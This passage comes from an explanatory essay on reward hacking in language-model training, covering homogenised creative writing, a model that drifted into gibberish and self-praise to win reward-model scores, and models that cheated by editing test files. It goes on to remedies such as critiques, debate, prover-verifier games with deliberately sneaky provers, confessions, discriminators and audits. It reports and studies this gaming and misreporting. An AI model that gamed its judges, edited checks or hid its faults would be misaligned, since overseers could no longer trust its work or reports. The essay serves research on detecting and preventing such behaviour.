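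This is good evidence that preferences correlate with typicality, but it doesn't show that raters prefer typicality itself. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. One of the four other datasets has labels from GPT-4 rather than people. The HelpSteer estimates of a, 0.57 and 0.65 depending on the base model, also can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log probability per token and the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer.

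Zhang and colleagues also measured variety at successive stages in the training of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. At each stage the model continued poems, and its score was 100% minus the average similarity between continuations of the same poem. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after the model learned to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after training on preference comparisons.

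Preference training therefore halved the remaining variety, as the theory predicts. But about 70% of the total loss came earlier, when the model was imitating examples and no rater was choosing between its answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found, however, that imitation can leave a model either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

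### The same story from many models

Zhang and colleagues asked one model three times for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". Each time, it wrote that a woman called Elara had vanished and that her side of the bed was cold. Any one of these openings might please a reader. A judge that scores one story at a time can't mark it down for resembling the others, so variety has no effect on the proxy reward. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes training methods intended to restore variety, for instance by rewarding novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

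In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for such repetition in more than 70 models. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, such as writing a motto or describing a product, and collected 50 answers to each. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

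Some models even used the same words. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, shared several phrases in their descriptions of a phone case. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because the same company made both. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

The similarity scores are hard to interpret. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are typically about 0.11. Two people answering the same question will also score far above that, because they are writing about the same thing.

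Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request. Some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

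Schaeffer and colleagues also found that language models often compare time to a river. They collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 more recent models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% mentioned a river, compared with 90.2% in the original researchers' data for 43 other models. However, metaphors about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Without knowing how often people choose that metaphor today, it is unclear whether the models use it more than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people to write metaphors, but they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models, so they did not use the submissions.

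Models can also produce more variety than they show by default. When Zhang and colleagues asked the Tulu model for several continuations with a probability for each, its variety score stayed at around 30% throughout training. The probabilities may not be necessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers at once worked about as well. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. But many more answers couldn't be sorted, and the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

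The newest models may have moved away from the plots of older ones. *IdeaLens* (2026) describes a detector that identifies AI-written stories by their ideas instead of their wording. At the stricter of two thresholds, it caught 97.0% of stories by five older models, but 78.5% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, 62.8% by GPT-6 Astra, and about 51% by Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The newer stories therefore differ from the older ones, but they may still resemble each other just as much. For example, a model could replace Elara with another heroine and use her just as often. Another detector, Pangram 4, still recognised at least 99% of the newer models' stories, so their writing remains distinctive in some way.

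### Trained writers and casual readers

The best evidence on who likes AI prose comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), which compared models with trained writers. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The same writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages without knowing which came from a model. The writers never judged their own passages.

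In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors before it wrote. The table gives the share of comparisons in which judges chose the AI passage. The shares for the prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios the study reports.

| Judges | Prompted AI: better written | Prompted AI: closer to the author's style | Fine-tuned AI: better written | Fine-tuned AI: closer to the author's style |
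|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 29% | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 51% | 70% | 80% |

As critics of AI prose would expect, general readers mildly preferred the prompted models' passages, while trained writers clearly disliked them. General readers also hardly agreed with one another about which passage was better written. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers. If a developer used general readers' choices as a reward, the readers' individual tastes would largely cancel out, and training would amplify the small preference they shared.

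The more confidently Pangram classified a prompted passage as AI-written, the less the trained writers liked it. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship. General readers were much less sensitive to whatever the detector was picking up.

After the model was fine-tuned, the trained writers reversed their preference and chose its work more often than not. Because of this reversal and the blind judging, prejudice against machines can't explain their earlier verdict. The fine-tuned model had learned by imitating books, not from anyone's approval, which suggests that the prompted prose fell short of what the model could write. Post-training on human preferences may have encouraged the weaker style, but the study didn't test a version of the model from before that training.

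The passages were also short imitations, and a writer who is good in her own voice may be less good at imitating Rushdie's. Still, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes interviews in which expert writers who had preferred the AI passages came to doubt their own judgement of good writing.

Jiang and colleagues found similar disagreement over everyday requests. They had 25 people rate each answer or compare each pair, and the raters often disagreed widely. Reward models and LLM judges matched the average human rating less well on answers that divided people and on answers of similar quality. Some of that drop is statistical, because any two measures correlate less when the items hardly differ in quality. But a reward model has to give one of two equally liked stories the higher score, and training then favours that story as though people had preferred it.

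### A model that praised its own writing

Some failures in creative writing don't depend on anyone's taste. In *Writing-Zero*, a study from the Chinese company Alibaba, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter base model on writing tasks, mostly in Chinese. One run used an ordinary reward model, trained on about 200,000 human comparisons, to give each text a single score. The base model's writing degenerated into largely unreadable gibberish.

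This model nevertheless scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, the highest score in the comparison. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.55. On the researchers' own test, the model scored 2.83, against 3.20 for DeepSeek-R1. That test also relied on a reward model, but one whose scores closely followed human judgements of the same kind of writing. One look at the text would have exposed the problem, as with the nonsense that Liu and colleagues' judges marked highly for creative writing.

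A less obvious fault was that the model added explanations of how well its text met the request, even when the text didn't meet it. These explanations took up 417 of the 1,872 units of length in an average response, or 22%. The model could learn to do this because the reward model scored the whole response, including the self-praise.

Jia and colleagues then tried a judge that compares two texts. It writes principles suited to the task, then a critique, then a score for each text. During training, the algorithm picks one of the model's responses at random, and the judge compares the others with it. A response earns +1 if the judge scores it higher and −1 otherwise. The resulting model, Writing-Zero, scored 3.84 on the researchers' test, and self-praise made up only 4% of its average response.

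| | Trained on single scores | Writing-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Researchers' own test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Average length of response | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of self-praise | 417 | 58 |

The comparing judge was less accurate than the single-score reward model. On a test set of cultural and creative writing, it agreed with human preferences 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the reward model. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the better result may not be due entirely to the comparing judge.

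Human evaluators compared only versions that had learned from example answers before reinforcement learning. On 166 requests, they preferred the version trained with the comparing judge 28 times and the version trained on single scores 18 times, with 120 ties. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Neither version collapsed into gibberish, so if a model already writes competently before reinforcement learning, the choice of judge may matter less than the main experiment suggests.

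*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) also favours judges that explain their verdicts, arguing that most reward models for stories give a score with no explanation of why one story is better. Developers can inspect an explanation, but it doesn't guarantee that the verdict is sound. Liu and colleagues' judges also wrote out their reasoning, and the policy still learned to fool them.

### When "hollow" only means "not to my taste"

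Someone could accept all these findings and still reject the word "hollow". If a man asks for a birthday poem for his sister and she loves it, the poem has done what he wanted. A poet who finds it trite is judging it by a standard that neither of them asked for. The general readers who preferred prompted AI passages can likewise reject the trained writers' standard, since nobody has shown that these readers would have been better off with the other passages.

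This defence works for much light fiction and verse for special occasions, and for many choices of style. It also applies to some complaints about sameness, because a reader who wants one bedtime story loses nothing if thousands of other families hear a similar one.

The defence is weaker when the people who approved the text aren't its readers. A rater who compares two openings may choose the one with more vivid imagery, then find the same imagery exhausting over 300 pages. The defence also doesn't cover Jia and colleagues' gibberish, which got a high score from a reward model but pleased no human reader. Readers can also end up with less variety to choose from, even if each of them is satisfied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.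 A magazine editor choosing among 200 submissions would notice the similarity even if each author was pleased with the result.

Taste settles even less when a text makes claims about the world. Suppose an essay argues that a city should remove its bus lanes because traffic sped up when another city did so. Readers are entitled to prefer the essay's tone and opening anecdote, but their preference doesn't affect whether traffic sped up or whether removing the lanes caused it. Hosking and colleagues' experiment with assertive texts suggests that readers may not judge style and accuracy separately. An essay can therefore win approval for its claims through the quality of its prose, and a single overall rating would reward the prose and the claims together.

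## Methods that reduce the problem, and their limits

The most direct remedy for reward hacking on hard-to-check work is to help the judge notice more. For example, a reader of the essay on bus lanes would judge its argument better if someone pointed out that traffic had also sped up in cities that kept their bus lanes. Developers can also change what they reward, or limit how strongly training optimises for the reward. Most of the measured gains come from tasks where the researchers knew the right answers, so it is often unclear how much would carry over to an essay or a research plan.

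### Critiques written by models

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes an early attempt to help human judges. Researchers trained language models to describe flaws in summaries, and evaluators who saw these critiques found flaws much more often. Larger models were better at criticising their own work, and size improved the critiques more than the summaries. This is encouraging because critics have to improve as the models they criticise improve. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to bugs in programs.

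The effect on training depends on which mistakes the critiques prevent. The judge in the earlier worked example accepted 90% of right answers, 50% of polished wrong answers and 10% of visibly unfinished ones. If critiques cut its acceptance of polished wrong answers to 20% and change nothing else, right answers gain share about five times as fast as polished wrong ones at the start of training. Without critiques, right answers gained share only about a third as fast as polished wrong ones. But on questions the policy can't answer, the judge still accepts polished wrong answers twice as often as unfinished ones, so training still favours polish there, though more slowly.

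A critic model can help raters find more flaws without making their judgments more accurate, because a critique can also persuade a rater that a sound sentence is wrong. The critic must itself be trained with a reward, and if developers reward it whenever a rater agrees with an objection, it can learn to raise objections that sound damaging, whether or not they are correct. To prevent this, somebody has to know which objections are correct.

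### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models defend opposite answers before a weaker judge. Each model gains by exposing the other's false claims, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarises early experiments on debate, which gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates between people did not make human judges with limited time more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and optimised them only to persuade, without giving them the right answers. The debates still helped both people and weaker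 models judge more accurately.

Consultancy is a weak baseline because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser will be right only half the time. Debate can beat it mainly by letting the judge hear the other side. Most of these experiments also used questions about a fictional story, and the debaters supported their answers with verified quotations. The debaters knew more than the judge because they had the text, not because they could follow harder reasoning. Quotations can show the judge parts of a text they haven't read, but they don't help a judge who has read all the evidence and can't understand it.

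Suppose two models debate whether a drug is safe for people with kidney disease. One cites a trial in which treated patients did no worse than others. Its opponent replies that the sickest patients dropped out, and the first model answers that a statistical correction accounts for the dropouts. The judge must then decide whether that correction is valid. If the judge gets such questions right only 55% of the time, the debate will reach the right answer about 55% of the time, however well both sides argued up to that point.

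Debate can still work if the models can break the disputed step into parts that the judge can check, such as how many patients left each group. But a debater defending a false answer benefits from steering towards steps that are hard to break down. It can also make an argument so long that its opponent can't find the faulty step, even if the opponent can tell the conclusion is wrong. Training that rewards winning makes this worse, because the debaters learn whatever persuades the judge on points the judge can't follow. In the persuasion experiments with UK adults, a large amount of evidence was often what persuaded people.

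### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Developers can also train the policy to write work that is easier to check. This may be necessary even when the reward is sound. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded only correct answers. The model became accurate, but it began solving each problem several ways within one response, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible, though they still reached the right answer. Contractors who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

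The researchers' remedy uses a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier, which in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. (This verifier is a fallible model, not a ground-truth verifier.) Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using the problems' known answers.
2. The prover writes solutions under instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. It earns a reward for correct, convincing solutions when helpful and for wrong, convincing ones when sneaky.

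The verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions too, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9 but claimed five times 9 was 36. By the third round, it used the wrong multiplier to get 15 for Shawna's age, but every later calculation was correct.

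By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, and the prover solved more problems than the original. However, its accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for this method and 80% for training for correctness alone.

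The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. With a verifier a tenth the size of the one in the main experiment, training became unstable. With one as large as the prover, the verifier stopped becoming harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. The researchers couldn't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused these problems.

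They also tried a version closer to ordinary RLHF, in which the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. They trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then used its outputs to train a better verifier. Over several rounds, the verifier generally took longer to fool, but contractors did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. This was a pilot study with design flaws, but it suggests that training against a verifier that takes longer to fool doesn't necessarily produce work that people can check.

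The experiments relied on known answers to train the verifier and reward the prover, and they used a single set of fairly easy problems. For medical explanations or research plans, nobody could label enough outputs as correct to repeat the procedure. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model trained to be clear on problems with known answers might stay clear on problems without them, but they did not test this.

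Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy that can come from training a model to write checkable solutions. They divided the work between two models: a solver trained only to get the right answer, and a translator that rewrites its solution so that a weaker model can check it. On a set of school maths problems, the solver reached 57.0% accuracy and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single model trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues did reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this score may have been lowered because the single model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of using two models.

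They also didn't ask people to check the translations, so the experiment shows that translation preserves accuracy but not that it helps readers. A clear translation may not describe how the solver found its answer. This hardly matters for checking a proof, which can be checked without knowing how it was found. It matters more for a forecast, where a reader may want to know what the prediction was based on.

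### Feedback after the consequences

Because users rate advice before they know how it turned out, a chatbot can earn a better rating by raising their expectations instead of improving its advice. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating until a second model has simulated the outcome.

The main test was a marketplace like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, where only the chatbot can see which products have the feature the shopper wants. In ordinary training, a simulated shopper talks to the chatbot, decides what to buy and rates the service. In the new method, the shopper learns whether the product had the feature before rating the service. A language model played the shopper and supplied the 10,000 comparisons used for training.

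The researchers then had 200 people use the trained chatbots. Participants rated the service before and after learning the outcome, and buyers could return what they had bought. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8.

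| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. The improvement also carried over slightly to other tasks. On a hallucination benchmark, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training with simulated outcomes but fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

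Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator used to predict outcomes doesn't need to be accurate. If the conversation isn't part of its input, the chatbot can't improve the forecast through persuasion, so the simulator's errors don't reward misleading the user. The chatbot can still exploit errors in the forecasts themselves. Suppose the simulator predicts that one treatment will help 60% of patients when it really helps 20%, and correctly predicts that another will help 50%. A chatbot trained on these simulated outcomes will learn to recommend the worse treatment, even if it never exaggerates anything.

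The simulator could hardly make such a mistake in the marketplace, because a table listed every product's features. No such table exists for advice about a career or a chronic illness, and the consequences may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't find out whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. A reward with the same gap could encourage a model to be too cautious, much as filtering out false confirmations did in Williams and colleagues' booking task.

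### A separate reward for admitting faults

A model may have information about its own shortcuts that isn't available to any judge. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its shortcuts. After the model answers, it is told to write a confession that lists what the answer should have done, whether it did so, and where the model was uncertain. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

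In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, but the first sentence, labelled 12, has 11 words. The labels could mislead a grader who trusted them. The model wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That average is out of all cases, including those where the model behaved properly, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. That share would be about 7% if the model misbehaved in 60% of cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in 20%.

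OpenAI also tested whether a poor judge would corrupt the confessions, by training a model with an easily fooled judge that scored both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, and a stronger evaluator scored those answers lower as training went on. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI suggests that an honest account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a consistent false one. This result is especially relevant to work that is hard to check, because the confession judge did not need to know the right answer.

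However, the stronger evaluator was still a stand-in for the truth. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. A developer can use them to find a faulty judge or a badly designed task. Deducting points from the answer for what the confession admits would undermine the method, because the model would then lose reward for being honest.

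Most failures to confess happened because the model had misunderstood an instruction or hadn't noticed a mistake. This seriously limits how useful confessions are on hard-to-check tasks. If a model leaves an important paper out of a literature review because it doesn't know the paper exists, it probably won't confess the omission. Confessions seem better suited to the agents Greenblatt described, which often identified their own omissions as soon as he asked. But these agents might confess selectively, admitting a minor formatting error but not that a third of the work is missing, so the judge has to assess whether a confession is complete as well as accurate.

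### Rubrics with more penalties

Rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include, so penalising errors more heavily seems like an obvious fix. However, Gunjal and colleagues saw no benefit from their model-written criteria for faults.

Even a well-written penalty depends on how many errors the judge finds. In the earlier example, a longer answer contained 20 more claims and two more errors. Suppose five of the extra claims earn a point each. If the judge finds every error, the padding lowers the score when the deduction is more than 2.5 points per error. If the judge finds only 30% of errors, the deduction has to exceed about 8.3 points. A deduction that large would severely punish thorough answers if the judge sometimes mistook true claims for false ones.

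Developers can also add criteria as new faults appear in the policy's outputs, instead of trying to predict them all. Kirchner and colleagues did something similar when they gave the verifier new sneaky solutions in each round, but they had an answer key to identify those solutions as wrong. For medical explanations, an expert would have to read the outputs regularly to find new faults. Motwani and colleagues' rubrics also change, but they add criteria on a schedule rather than in response to the policy's faults.

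### Limiting how far training goes

If optimisation amplifies a judge's mistakes, developers can optimise less, usually by penalising KL divergence from the starting model. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this penalty on arithmetic problems. The model had to write a program that combined given numbers to reach a target, and return a test file unchanged, but it could cheat by editing the file so that any program passed.

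The researchers first trained the model on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 10% of which cheated. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for passing the returned test. At all three penalty settings they tried, including no penalty, the model ended up cheating more than 96% of the time.

The penalty probably had so little effect because it was small compared with the reward for passing the test. If the starting model cheats 10% of the time, a policy that always cheats can be as little as 2.3 nats away from it. At the strongest setting, 0.01 points per nat, that distance subtracts about 0.02 points, while passing the test adds 1 point. A much larger penalty might stop the cheating, but it would also discourage changes that don't involve cheating. When Damani and colleagues raised the penalty in a story-writing task, the stories became somewhat more like human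 ones, but their scores from the judge improved less.

Developers can also stop training early, for example when the policy's probabilities suggest that it has stopped learning from the rubric. Stopping preserves whatever the policy gained before the decline began, but it does not remove faults that were already being rewarded. Developers also need a reliable sign of when to stop, and Kirchner and colleagues say they know of no principled way to choose a stopping point that keeps solutions legible.

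Using several reward models reduces the effect of any one model's mistakes. Suppose each of three models accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. If an answer must be accepted by all three, about 73% of right answers pass but fewer than 3% of wrong ones do.

Judges' mistakes are rarely independent, though. If one wrong answer in ten has a fault that all three judges miss, at least 10% of wrong answers will pass, and training will make answers with that fault more common. Liu and colleagues' policy, for example, fooled three judges at once. Judges may share fewer weaknesses if they come from different companies or are given different evidence, such as a paper for one and the code behind it for another.

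### Learning from examples of good work

Damani and colleagues had more success with a discriminator, a second model that learns to distinguish the policy's outputs from a set of demonstrations. The reward was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an output was a demonstration, multiplied by 1 if the output passed the automatic check and by 0 if it failed. An output therefore had to pass the check and resemble the demonstrations to earn a high reward.

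In the arithmetic task, the share of problems the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%, and it cheated only about 1% of the time. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell. The researchers suspect that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as a sign of the model's output.

An ideal discriminator would behave this way. If demonstrations of one type have frequency ρ and the policy produces the same type with frequency π, the probability that such an output is a demonstration is

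ρ / (ρ + π).

If 10% of demonstrations cheat and the policy cheats half the time, a cheating solution scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and an honest one scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. Unlike with a fixed judge, cheating earns less reward as it becomes more common. By the same formula, however, a policy that cheated less than its demonstrators would be rewarded for cheating more, until it matched their 10%. The formula can't explain a rate as low as 1%, so that result may depend on details of this task or of the training.

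Multiplying the two numbers also mattered. If the developers had added them, a cheating solution that the discriminator recognised with certainty would still earn 1 point for passing the test. Honest attempts that the discriminator scored at 0.5 and that passed 20% of the time would average only 0.7. With multiplication, the cheating solution earns nothing and the honest attempts average 0.1.

The story-writing task is closer to hard-to-check work, because its automatic check was a language model that compared each story with a human-written one. A different judge, GPT-5.5, preferred the trained model's stories to the human ones 22% of the time, up from 2% before training. Training on the first judge's verdicts alone gave a slightly higher win rate but a narrower range of stories. More than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. The discriminator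 kept the stories more varied and closer to human ones, but no humans evaluated the results.

When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. It worked better with short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. Damani and colleagues say that this kind of adversarial training remains unstable and that their method needs both a check and a fair number of demonstrations.

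Checking whether an output resembles good examples is a weak safeguard for factual work. An invented citation can resemble a real one, and a discriminator that doesn't look it up may not detect the fake. Cheating in the arithmetic task left a visible trace in the test file, but a false sentence in a medical explanation may look exactly like a true one.

### Designing incentives instead of patching exploits

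Developers often respond to reward hacking by finding an exploit and blocking it, but the policy may then start using another, as Lyu and colleagues found. Patching is likely to fall further behind as training grows, because each score gives the policy some information about the judge, and a single run can produce a million scores. The judge gets more information about what people want only when someone supplies it.

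Human organisations face a similar problem, because a manager can't check everything an employee does. Companies and courts separate the people who do the work from those who audit it, keep records of past offences, allow appeals, and give people legitimate ways to report problems. They do this instead of trying to list every possible fraud in advance. Developers could build the same features into training, so that honest work becomes the easier way to earn a reward.

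One such feature is a way for the model to report that a task is impossible. Without it, a model given an impossible task can earn a reward only by cheating or bluffing. In the experiments with DeepSeek v4 Pro, letting the model ask the user a question nearly eliminated cheating on an impossible programming task. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such option when the agents' research failed.

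Without a penalty for unsuccessful appeals, a model could learn to appeal against every difficult task. Developers could therefore require evidence, such as proof that a file is missing, and make the model state the probability that a reviewer will uphold the appeal. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a rejected appeal is 0.81 points if the model stated a 90% chance of success and 0.01 if it stated 10%. To encourage justified appeals, developers would also have to include some tasks they know to be impossible and penalise the model for pretending to complete them.

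Random audits could catch faults that the ordinary judge and the model's own confession both miss. Suppose an undetected fault earns 1 point, and experts audit 5% of outputs and find 80% of the faults in them. They catch 4% of all faults, so the penalty for each caught fault has to exceed 24 points for faults to lose points on average. If the experts find only 30%, the penalty has to exceed about 66 points. Audits therefore deter faults least in the work that is hardest to check, and very large penalties make every mistaken accusation more damaging.

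A judge can also learn from past exploits, as Kirchner and colleagues' verifier did, and look for new ones. But a judge rewarded for finding fault may start to fail good work for trivial reasons, and the policy would then learn to write defensively, with a caveat on every sentence. Appeals could limit this if a different judge hears them.

Nobody appears to have tested a complete multi-level review system on hard-to-check work. The final judge, usually a human expert, can also be wrong. Science already has independent reviewers, appeals and occasional audits, yet peer review remains unreliable. Extra levels of review help most when someone who looks closely can see the fault, such as an edited test file or a skipped experiment. They don't settle whether a research question is worth asking if experts can't agree, because another review only adds another opinion.
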